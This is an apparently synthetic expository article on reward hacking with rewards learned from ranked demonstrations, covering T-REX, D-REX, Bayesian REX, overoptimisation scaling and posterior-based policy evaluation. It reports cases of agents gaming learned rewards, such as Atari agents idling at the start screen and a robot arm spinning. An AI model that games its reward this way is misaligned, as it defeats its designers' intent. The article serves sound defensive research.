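# Detecting and resisting reward hacking with Bayesian posteriors and ensembles over learned rewards

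## Why a reward learned from rankings can be exploited

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the reward function used in training but does badly at what the designers intended. The risk grows when the reward function is an estimate fitted to a small set of examples of better and worse behaviour. Some defences keep many plausible reward functions instead of one and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This approach grew out of imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recorded examples, and researchers now also apply it to language models.

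In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts. At each moment it is in some *state*, such as the current screen of a video game, and its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and the *return* of a run is the sum of those numbers, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. Because the game and the policy may both involve chance, researchers compare policies by expected return, the average over many runs. Training adjusts the policy to raise that average.

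The obvious choice of reward function often goes wrong. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups and ignored the track. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from behaviour instead of having someone write it by hand, and assumes that the demonstrator was trying to maximise that reward. This could let everyday users program a robot by showing it what to do (Brown, 2020, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). But many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good. The usual methods also look for a reward that makes the demonstrator near-optimal, so if the demonstrator performs poorly, an agent trained on that reward will too.

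### Fitting a reward to rankings

Ranked demonstrations ease both problems. These are recorded runs of a task, often poor ones, with labels saying which run is better than which. To connect labels to rewards, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If R(i) and R(j) are the returns of two runs, the probability that a judge prefers run j to run i is

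$$P(j \succ i)=\frac{e^{R(j)}}{e^{R(i)}+e^{R(j)}}$$

The predicted probability of a ranking depends only on the difference between the two returns. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95, so the model allows for some mistaken labels. Fitting a reward means searching for the R that makes the observed labels most probable. This is ordinary classification, and the agent doesn't need to play the game during fitting.

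Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) built the method T-REX on this idea in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. For each of eight Atari games, they took 12 recordings from partly trained agents and ranked them by true score. A neural network took four consecutive frames, with the score and number of lives masked, and output a single number as the reward. Because 12 recordings are very few for training a network, for most of the games they cut the recordings into 6,000 pairs of snippets and labeled each pair by the ranking of the recordings it came from. They then used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train a policy on the network's output for 50 million frames.

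The resulting policies beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the best recording scored 32 and T-REX averaged 221. In the shooting game Beam Rider, the best recording scored 1,332 and T-REX averaged 3,336. The exception was Hero, where T-REX scored 0 and the best recording scored 13,235. The T-REX results are the best of three training attempts, so they somewhat overstate its typical performance. When online workers supplied the rankings, with between 63% and 88% of pairs ranked correctly, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five games.

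A policy can outperform every demonstration because the reward network learns what distinguished the better demonstrations from the worse ones, and training then pushes the policy to do more of it. If the better Breakout games had more broken bricks, a game with even more gets a higher reward. This extrapolation relies on the learned reward in states that no demonstration reached.

### What the rankings leave open

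How far that trust can go is partly a matter of mathematics. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduced D-REX, a variant of T-REX that makes its own rankings by adding random actions to an imitation of the demonstrator. They also proved a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrations. Write J* for the best achievable true return and J_D for the average true return of the demonstrations. The trained policy is certain to do better than J_D if

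$$J^{*}-J_{D} \;>\; \epsilon_{\Phi}+\frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_{\infty}}{1-\gamma}$$

The term ε_Φ measures how far the trained policy's feature counts are from those of the optimal policy. A policy's feature counts, written Φ, are the totals of each reward feature it collects in an average run. The other term contains the learned reward's largest error in any state, including states far from every demonstration. When γ is 0.99, the term multiplies that error by 200, so an error of 0.01 per step contributes 2 units of return. T-REX often succeeds even when nobody knows whether the condition holds, but rankings don't bound the error in states that are missing from the demonstrations.

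Rankings rule out many possible rewards. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w. Then each label "j is better than i" requires w·(Φ_j − Φ_i) > 0, which eliminates some of the possible weights. Brown and colleagues calculate that if these constraints were random, each would eliminate about half of the remaining wrong weights, and seven would eliminate 99%. Real labels are less informative. Twelve recordings yield 66 pairs, but all 66 draw on the same 12 runs, and if two features rise together in all of those runs, no pair can distinguish their effects on the reward.

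Survival time is the standard example, since better players usually last longer. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) measured four Beam Rider policies of increasing skill in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, the paper that introduced Bayesian REX. The average score rose at every step, from 481 to 2,587, and so did the average game length, from 1,373 to 2,965 frames. Rewarding points, frames or any positively weighted sum of the two would therefore rank the four policies in the same order.

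Confusing a long game with a good one does more harm in some games than in others. Brown and colleagues, who developed D-REX, trained agents on a reward of +1 for every time step and nothing else. In Beam Rider such an agent scored 5,584, well above the best demonstration's 2,216. In the driving game Enduro it scored 0 and in the submarine game Seaquest 1, because in both games the episode continues even if the agent does nothing. Learned rewards had the same problem. Some agents trained with early versions of D-REX stayed at the start screen and collected small rewards almost endlessly. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four recordings of an idle agent, ranked below everything else, which they could do because they had already seen the hack. In Pong, the reward learned by T-REX came to favour long games that neither side clearly won.

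Two details of T-REX make it especially easy for the learned reward to include a survival bonus. First, in all the games but Enduro, the method compares snippets of equal length. Adding a constant to the reward of every state therefore raises both snippets' totals by the same amount, which cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. As a result, the labels cannot show whether an extra time step is worth +0.1 or −0.1, though the sign can decide whether an agent stalls or hurries. Second, before policy training, the method passes the network's output through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so every extra step gets a positive reward. The D-REX paper included the +1 experiment because of this worry. Its learned reward beat the plain bonus in every game except Pong, so it had captured more than survival.

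This kind of ambiguity would do little harm if the policy stayed near the demonstrations, where the candidate rewards roughly agree, but training moves it away. Training reinforces any change that raises the learned reward, whether the gain is real or an error. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) names this as a weakness of both T-REX and D-REX, which optimise a fixed reward while the agent reaches states absent from the data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) measured the harm on a simulated robot arm meant to reach for a target. The learned reward ordered 96.6% of unseen test pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it learned to spin the arm. Under the learned reward, that policy scored 45.0 and a policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4. Under the true reward, they scored −42.7 and −5.6 respectively.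 The test accuracy had measured the learned reward only on runs like those in the training set.

### Hackable rewards and overoptimisation

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Two reward functions form a *hackable* pair if some change of policy raises expected return under one and lowers it under the other. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each truly worth 1. If the robot's reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, no increase in that reward can lower the true value. If it covers only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much. If all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, every pair is hackable unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

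A learned reward will almost never pass that test, so the definition does little to identify which policies to worry about. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, on whose behaviour the substitute reward correlates with the true one. A policy optimised for the substitute is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. The idle Atari agent also meets this definition if the demonstrator serves as the base, because it scores nothing, which is less than even a poor demonstrator scores.

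Overoptimisation is the measurable case in which further training raises the learned reward while true performance falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) treats it as a special case of reward hacking. In its experiments, a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, so the researchers could track true and learned reward side by side. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and later declines. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ.

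More rankings delay the decline, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which multiplies the maximum gain by only about 1.4. The formula closely fitted experiments on language models, though these too used a large model in place of human judges. If it holds more widely, collecting more labels is an inefficient way to guard against overoptimisation.

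### Why the highest-scoring policy disappoints

Part of the problem arises even without a misleading feature. Suppose three policies are all worth exactly zero, and we estimate the value of each with an independent, unbiased error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85. With a hundred such policies, it will average 2.5. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this is a general effect. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to be lower than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest estimate favours overestimated options as well as good ones.

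*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the shortfall as (1 − h²)·σ·κ, excluding any bias in the measurements. Here σ is the spread of the estimates, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. If half the variance is real, the candidate with the highest estimate out of a hundred is overestimated by about 1.25σ. Policy training does not draw independent candidates from a list, so such figures do not carry over exactly, but selection still produces overestimates, and a long training run searches through far more than a hundred policies.

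Better models do not necessarily prevent this. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment rule could beat a random one. When they used fitted models both to choose a rule and to evaluate it, the estimated employment gains were still around 60%. The gains stayed large and stable when they refitted the model on resampled data. Comparing several models may therefore miss such errors, because models with the same bias will show the same false gains.

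### Doubt about the reward and luck in the game

A policy's return can be uncertain for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the game and in the policy's actions. One Beam Rider policy that Brown and colleagues trained with Bayesian REX averaged 5,505 points over 30 games, with a standard deviation of 2,121. The standard error of that average is about 390 points, and playing 3,000 games would reduce it to about 39. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing the reward function. New rankings or other evidence about what people want can reduce it, but playing more games cannot.

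Aleatoric uncertainty can be low when uncertainty about the true reward is high. An agent that never acts plays nearly the same game every time, so its aleatoric uncertainty is tiny. But the value of its behaviour depends entirely on whether the true reward is for points or for time, and the rankings may provide almost no evidence about which. Measuring the spread of scores between runs would miss this hack, but comparing the same average run under different rewards exposes it.

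A collection of plausible rewards can be used both to detect a hack and to resist one. To detect a hack, one computes a finished policy's expected return under every reward in the collection and looks at the low end as well as the average. Bayesian REX flagged an idle Beam Rider agent in this way. To resist a hack, one trains the agent to maximise a cautious summary of the whole collection, so that it gains little from behaviour that scores well under only a few of the rewards. Both uses require the hack to score badly under at least some rewards in the collection.

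## Sampling a posterior over rewards from ranked demonstrations

One way to build such a collection is Bayesian inference. It begins with a *prior*, which gives each reward function a probability before anyone looks at the demonstrations. It multiplies the prior by the *likelihood*, the probability of those demonstrations if that reward function were the true one. After rescaling so that they sum to 1, the products form the *reward posterior*:

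$$P(R\mid D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid R)\,P(R)$$

Reward functions that explain the demonstrations equally well, and that had the same prior, end up with equal probability.

For realistic tasks, researchers can't derive a formula for the posterior, so they draw samples from it. This gives a long list of reward functions in which the more probable ones appear more often. They usually use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves step by step from one reward function to a nearby one and computes the likelihood of every candidate. The speed of sampling therefore depends on how quickly each likelihood can be computed.

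### The cost of solving the task for every candidate

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to learn rewards this way. Their data were records of which action an expert took in which state, and they assumed that the expert tends to choose good actions. In the form that later papers use, the probability of action a in state s is

$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q^{*}(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\alpha Q^{*}(s,b)}}$$

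Here Q*(s,a), the *optimal Q-value*, is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. The number α measures trust in the expert. If two actions have Q-values of 5 and 4, an expert with α = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and an expert with α = 3 picks it 95% of the time.

Q* assumes optimal behavior after the first action, so computing it for a candidate reward means solving the whole task for that reward. This takes a lot of computation, because MCMC may go through thousands of candidates. Ramachandran and Amir reduced the work with a sampler named PolicyWalk, which keeps the best policy for the current reward and checks whether it is still the best under the proposed reward. PolicyWalk solves the task again only if the policy is no longer the best, and it starts from the old policy, which usually needs little change. This was fast enough for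 their test problems, which had between 10 and 1,000 states.

Atari games have far too many states for that, and solving one requires training a reinforcement-learning agent. Brown and colleagues estimate that a single sample would take more than 10 hours on a high-end graphics card. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century. Recent work still requires repeated computation, even on small problems. The method in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) runs 100 rounds of value updates each time it evaluates the likelihood.

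The 2007 paper also showed how to find the policy with the highest mean return, meaning expected return averaged over the posterior. A fixed policy's expected return is linear in the reward, so averaging its return over all the sampled rewards gives the same number as computing its return under the average reward. One can therefore average the samples and train a single policy on the result. However, that policy may still do terribly under a minority of the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir also warned against using the single most probable reward (the *maximum a posteriori* or MAP estimate) instead, because it can be unrepresentative when the posterior has several peaks.

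### A likelihood built on rankings

Bayesian REX avoids the cost by changing the data. It takes ranked demonstrations and uses the Bradley-Terry model as the likelihood:

$$P(D,\mathcal{P}\mid R)=\prod_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}}\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}+e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}$$

The product runs over all labeled pairs in which run τ_j ranks above run τ_i, R(τ) is the total reward the candidate assigns to run τ, and β measures trust in the labels. T-REX searched for the one reward network that best fits such labels, while Bayesian REX samples from the whole posterior. To evaluate a candidate, it adds up the rewards along each recorded run and compares the totals. This doesn't require playing the game or training a policy, and the ranking can leave some pairs out. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) had already presented the method in this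 form at a workshop.

Using rankings instead of expert actions loses some information. Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood compares the expert's action with every action the expert passed over, because Q* assigns values to those too, whereas a ranking compares only recorded runs. Two expert runs of 20 steps contain up to 40 informative choices, but two ranked runs contain one comparison.

### Learning the features

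A ranking likelihood alone would still be slow if every candidate were a full neural network. Bayesian REX therefore trains a network once to compress the screen into 64 numbers, the features φ(s), and samples only the weights on those features. The input is four frames, as in T-REX. Since the true score is off limits, Brown and colleagues train the network on five tasks whose answers are available from the recordings and their ranking:

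- Ranking: predict which of two snippets comes from the better run.
- Inverse dynamics: given the features of two consecutive states, predict the action taken between them. This mostly requires attention to the agent's own movement.
- Forward dynamics: given the features and an action, predict the next features, five steps in a row. Short-term changes on the screen matter here.
- Temporal distance: given two states from the same run, estimate how many steps lie between them, which requires some measure of long-term progress.
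- Reconstruction: redraw the four frames from the 64 numbers. (The network for this is a variational autoencoder.)

The last four are self-supervised because they need no labels from people. In every task except reconstruction, a single layer maps the features to the prediction. This encourages the network to store information so that a weighted sum of the features can recover it, and the reward will be such a sum.

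The training data are the same 12 recordings per game that T-REX used, mostly cut into 60,000 pairs of snippets. In videos of the resulting features published by Brown and colleagues, breaking a brick in Breakout often produces a small spike, while many features drift in one direction as the game goes on and so act as a clock. In Enduro, some features rise when the agent passes other cars. A clock feature makes it easy for a sampled reward function to reward survival. But it also lets different samples assign different values to survival, which they could not do if the features mixed time and brick-breaking inseparably.

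The network stays fixed after this stage. All the samples share the same 64 features, so the posterior captures uncertainty about the weights but not about the features. The 12 rankings first help train the features and then serve as evidence about the weights, which probably makes the posterior somewhat too confident.

### Where the speed comes from

Let m be the number of demonstrations, T the steps in each, N the number of samples, k the number of features and |R| the cost of one pass through the network. If each candidate changed the whole network, every step of every run would need a new pass, and the total cost would be O(mTN|R|). With fixed features, the reward is R(s) = wᵀφ(s), and the weights come out of the sum:

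$$R(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau}w^{\top}\phi(s)=w^{\top}\sum_{s\in\tau}\phi(s)=w^{\top}\Phi_{\tau}$$

The feature counts Φ_τ of a run don't depend on w. The program computes them once, with mT passes through the network, and stores them. After that, each candidate costs only mk multiplications, so the total is

$$O(mT|R|+mkN)$$

The number of passes through the network no longer grows with the number of samples. For 12 runs of, say, 2,000 steps and 100,000 samples, the first method needs 2.4 billion passes. The second needs 24,000 passes and about 77 million multiplications, which take a modern processor very little time.

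With all 66 pairs labeled, Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 samples in about 5 minutes on a laptop without using its graphics card. That is 3 milliseconds per sample, around 12 million times faster than 10 hours. The 5 minutes exclude pre-training the features, which ran on a graphics card, and training a policy on the result, which takes as long as for any other reward but is needed only once.

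### How the sampler moves

The sampler is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard form of MCMC. It starts from a random weight vector w of length 1. At each step, it creates a candidate by adding a little random noise to every weight and rescaling the result to length 1. It then divides the candidate's prior times likelihood by the same product for the current w. The candidate replaces w if this ratio is above 1, and otherwise replaces it with probability equal to the ratio. If w is not replaced, the sampler adds it to the list of samples again. Rewards with higher posterior probability tend to be repeated more often, which gives them a larger share of the samples.

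Doubling all the weights in w doesn't change how it ranks policies, but it makes correctly ordered pairs more probable under the model. Without a fixed length, a w that orders all the runs correctly could therefore keep improving its likelihood just by growing. Once the length is fixed, β determines how strongly the labels affect the posterior. Brown and colleagues set β = 1 in the Atari experiments. Even this value can be strict, because returns are sums over hundreds or thousands of steps. If a candidate gives two runs returns that differ by 10, the model gives a label in the wrong order a probability of about 1 in 22,000. That is reasonable for rankings taken from the game score, as these were, but hard to defend for rankings from online workers, who made far more mistakes than that in the T-REX study.

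The Atari runs took 200,000 steps, dropped the first 5,000 and thinned the rest by a factor of 20 to reduce the correlation between neighbouring samples. If thinning means keeping every twentieth sample, about 9,750 remain. These are still far from independent because each step is small. In most games the noise had a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight, which moves a vector of 64 weights by about 0.04, so twenty accepted steps move w only about 0.18 on a sphere of radius 1. Brown and colleagues list fast mixing, meaning that the chain covers the whole posterior quickly enough, among the assumptions behind their safety bounds.

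### An example with four rewards

A small case shows what the posterior does with rankings. Suppose that a shooting game has two features, hundreds of steps survived and enemies shot. There are three demonstrations with feature counts (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 5), ranked from worst to best, and only four candidate rewards, all equally probable beforehand. With β = 1 and all three pairs labeled, the calculation gives:

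| Candidate | Weights (survival, enemies) | Returns of the three runs | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4, 3.6, 5.8 | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| b | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.2, 1.2, 2.2 | 0.471 | 0.226 |
| c | (0, 1) | 1, 3, 5 | 0.762 | 0.366 |
| d | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.2, −0.2, −0.6 | 0.050 | 0.024 |

For candidate a, the returns differ by 2.2, 2.2 and 4.4, so the Bradley-Terry probabilities are 0.900, 0.900 and 0.988, and their product is 0.801. A sampler at a would accept a proposed move to b with probability 0.471/0.801, or 59%, and would always accept a proposed move from b to a.

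The rankings nearly eliminate d, which penalises shooting enemies and puts the runs in the wrong order. They don't show whether survival is good, irrelevant or bad, because survival and shooting rise together in these three runs. Candidate b penalises every step survived and still keeps almost a quarter of the probability. Averaging the four candidates by posterior probability gives a reward of about (0.11, 0.84), which slightly rewards survival and hides the candidates' disagreement about it.

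The likelihood in this example also counts a redundant label as new evidence. If a consistent judge ranks the first run below the second and the second below the third, the label comparing the first and third adds no information. Without that label, d would have a posterior probability of 7.1% instead of 2.4%. The same happens on a larger scale with 66 labels from 12 fully ranked runs, since the 11 comparisons between neighbours imply the other 55. Rewards that the rankings disfavour therefore get less probability than they should, and these may be the rewards that would have exposed a hack.

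### The prior on the worst demonstration

The prior in Bayesian REX gives every unit-length w the same probability, except that it gives zero probability to any w under which the worst demonstration has a negative total reward. (The formula in the appendix mistakenly tests whether an exponential is below zero, which can't happen, but the accompanying text states the rule clearly.) Brown and colleagues added this restriction because they wanted rewards on which a standard algorithm could train good policies. They regard it as harmless because, they write, the ranking likelihood doesn't change under affine transformations, which multiply the reward by a constant or add a constant to it. On this view, the prior only shifts the range of the returns.

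That is correct if one adds the same number to the total of every run. But a reward function pays per step. Adding b to every step raises the total of a run by b times its length, so the difference between two runs becomes

$$R(\tau_j)-R(\tau_i)+b\,(T_j-T_i)$$

The extra term disappears for snippets of equal length, as in T-REX, but the Bayesian REX sampler compares complete runs, which usually differ in length. In the four-reward example, adding 0.6 per hundred steps to candidate b turns it into (0, 0.8) and raises its likelihood from 0.471 to 0.665. Multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect on the likelihood as changing β.

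The sampler also has no constant term with which to shift a reward upwards, so it can only reject a candidate that fails the test. For any w that passes, −w fails, so the prior removes half of all possible weight vectors, including some that fit the rankings. The weights (−0.8, 0.6), for example, give the three example runs returns of −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. That order is correct, but the prior excludes these weights because the worst run's return is negative. Every remaining reward gives at least zero per step, on average, for playing as badly as the worst demonstrator, which favours rewards that encourage survival. Brown and colleagues remark that most learned rewards for Atari encourage longer play, and the prior may be part of the reason.

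### Comparison with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

The two likelihoods can only compete on problems small enough to solve repeatedly. Brown and colleagues used 100 random grids of 6 by 6 squares, where four known features determined the reward. They trained a policy on the posterior mean reward and measured its loss, the amount by which its true return fell short of the best possible. The columns give the number of demonstrations:

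| Method and data | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, optimal runs | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, ranked poor runs | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian IRL, the same kind of poor runs | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal runs ranked above random ones | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

With ten or more demonstrations, ranked poor runs were as useful as the same number of perfect ones. With only two demonstrations, Bayesian REX had a single comparison to learn from and did badly. Bayesian IRL (inverse reinforcement learning) did badly with any number of poor demonstrations because it treated the bad actions as good ones. A variant that accepts "good" and "bad" labels did better with 20 runs, but its loss was still between 0.84 and 2.11, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX.

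If all the demonstrations are optimal, the older method is the better choice. Brown and colleagues could still apply Bayesian REX by ranking the optimal runs above random ones, but its loss stopped improving at 0.034. This ranking only compares optimal play with random play and includes nothing of intermediate quality. The experiments are a fair test of the likelihoods, but an easy one for Bayesian REX because it receives the four correct features. On Atari, it has to learn 64 features from pixels.

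### Atari scores

On five Atari games, Brown and colleagues trained one policy on the posterior mean reward and another on the MAP reward, each for 50 million frames. They compared the true scores with those of T-REX and of GAIL, an older method that trains a policy to behave indistinguishably from the demonstrator:

| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean | Bayesian REX, MAP | T-REX | GAIL |
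|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

Both versions of Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration in every game, though the MAP policy did so only narrowly in Seaquest. The mean policy beat T-REX in three of the five games. In Space Invaders the difference is within the noise, since the mean policy's scores had a standard deviation of 483 over 30 games. GAIL can't use rankings and was given ten runs comparable to the best demonstration. It aims to match the demonstrator, so it was unlikely to do better.

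The higher scores can't be attributed to Bayesian averaging alone, because Bayesian REX also used the additional pre-training tasks and passed its rewards to the training algorithm without T-REX's sigmoid. Brown and colleagues found that omitting the sigmoid worked better. The safer conclusion is that sampling a posterior does not have to reduce performance.

In Enduro the mean policy scored more than three times as much as the MAP policy. This fits Ramachandran and Amir's warning about the most probable reward, but T-REX also relies on a single best-fitting reward and scored highest of all. The appendix of the Bayesian REX paper makes the comparison confusing, because two of its tables print the mean and MAP columns the other way round. Separate evaluation runs support the order given here. In those runs the mean policy averaged 497 in Enduro and 1,144 in Space Invaders, and the MAP policy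 134 and 928. (In Beam Rider the order of the two changes between evaluations, but there the scores vary too much from game to game to tell.)

One of the two affected tables tests the pre-training tasks separately. Since it is unclear how far the swap extends, it is best to take the higher of the two scores in each case:

| Game | Ranking task only | Self-supervised tasks only | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
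| Beam Rider | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

The self-supervised tasks are not enough by themselves. In Beam Rider and Enduro, they led to policies much worse than the best demonstration, presumably because no weighted sum of the features learned from them followed the score, a problem that careful sampling of w cannot fix. Adding them to the ranking task clearly helped in Beam Rider and helped slightly in two other games, but in Space Invaders the ranking task did much better without them.

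### Other ways to make Bayesian inference affordable

Another line of work keeps expert actions as the data and looks for a cheaper way to handle the Q-values. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the calculation round. Going from a reward to its optimal Q-values means solving the task, but the opposite direction takes only one step:

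$$R(s,a)=Q^{*}(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\Big]$$

The ValueWalk method therefore proposes Q-values, computes the reward that would produce them, and uses the Q-values to calculate the likelihood and the reward to calculate the prior. The calculation is also differentiable, so the sampler can use gradients to take long steps in promising directions instead of moving at random.

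On a grid with 144 states, PolicyWalk needed 246 seconds per effective sample (a count that discounts correlated samples), and ValueWalk needed 0.77. PolicyWalk with ValueWalk's gradient-based sampler took 18 seconds, so the better sampler made sampling about 13 times faster, and working with Q-values made it another 24 times faster. ValueWalk still took between 2 and 19 hours on three simple control problems, including landing a simulated spacecraft, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. AVRIL uses variational inference, which fits a distribution of a fixed shape to the posterior instead of sampling from it. It also keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values, which makes its reward posterior much too narrow. The experiments in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used PolicyWalk and ValueWalk to decide which demonstrations to request next,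 after a trial of the variational method gave unreliable uncertainty estimates.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two ideas in a method called QVIRL. A neural network outputs a mean and spread for each optimal Q-value and the correlations between Q-values, and the equation above turns these into a distribution over rewards. They checked it against ValueWalk's samples on 100 random grids. A state's true reward should fall inside a 90% interval 90% of the time, and it did so 90.1% of the time for QVIRL, 88.8% for ValueWalk and 52.1% for AVRIL.

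QVIRL did less well than ValueWalk in the tail of the posterior, where evidence of a hack would appear. The test trained policies to maximize average return over the worst 10% of the posterior. On a scale where random play under the true reward scores 0 and optimal play scores 100, the policy trained on ValueWalk's samples scored 62 on this measure and QVIRL's scored 50. Both policies were evaluated using ValueWalk's posterior.

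QVIRL also runs on Atari, where it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders with 20 expert recordings per game. These scores are close to the 20.0 and 740 achieved by a strong method that learns no posterior. Bajgar and colleagues describe QVIRL as the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels, although Brown and Niekum made nearly the same claim for Bayesian REX in 2019. The two claims are compatible only under a narrow definition of Bayesian IRL. QVIRL learns from expert actions and trains its whole network together with the posterior, whereas Bayesian REX needs rankings and fixes its features first. On Atari, Bajgar and colleagues tested how well QVIRL predicts the expert's actions but did not compare its reward posterior with the true reward, so the evidence for its calibration comes from the small grids.

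ValueWalk and QVIRL assume a demonstrator who usually acts well, so they can't replace rankings when the demonstrations are poor. In separate work on preferences, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still combines a Bradley-Terry likelihood with sampled weight vectors, and uses the vectors' disagreement to choose the next pair of runs to show a person. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) addresses the restriction to a few weights with PreferenceEKF, which can sample high-dimensional reward models such as neural networks. An earlier method for choosing questions was limited to linear models. Sampling at that scale could let a posterior include uncertainty about the features themselves, which Bayesian REX leaves out.

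## Testing a policy against the posterior

Once the sampler has produced thousands of plausible rewards, researchers can test a finished policy against all of them. Brown and colleagues call this problem *high-confidence policy evaluation for imitation learning*. Given a policy π, the demonstrations D and an error rate δ, the task is to find a number b such that

$$\Pr\big(V^{\pi}_{R^{*}}\ge b(\pi,D)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

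Here R* is the true reward function, which nobody observes, and V is the policy's expected return under it. With δ = 0.05, the true expected return should be at least b in 95% of cases.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem called off-policy evaluation, which means estimating a new policy's return from records of an old one. As Brown points out, those records contain samples of the true reward, and researchers usually know the policy that produced them. In imitation learning, researchers have only a record of what happened, without reward samples or a known policy, so all the test's assumptions about the reward have to come from the posterior.

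### The original bound on loss

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first solved the problem for small tasks. Their example is a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before using it, the hospital would want to know how much worse the robot might be than the best possible policy. If the answer is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations. The quantity to bound is therefore the policy's loss:

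$$L(\pi,R)=V^{*}_{R}-V^{\pi}_{R}$$

V* is the best achievable expected return under reward R. Brown and Niekum used a version of PolicyWalk to sample rewards from the posterior given expert actions, computed the loss under each sample, and took a high percentile of the losses, such as the 95th. In finance, this percentile is called *value at risk*, or VaR.

A simpler approach is to assume the worst. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the absolute weights add up to 1, the policy cannot fall short of the demonstrator by more than the largest gap between their feature counts on any single feature. This bound needs no posterior, but it allows for rewards that the demonstrations make very unlikely. Brown and Niekum compared the two bounds in a driving simulator. They provided one demonstration of 100 steps, in which the car changed lanes at random and avoided all collisions, and evaluated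 three policies:

| Driving policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on loss | 95th-percentile bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last. Cars occupy a lane at every step but collide only occasionally, so the largest gap in feature counts comes from the safe driver's preference for the right lane. The percentile bound gets the order right because it gives little weight to rewards that fit the demonstration badly.

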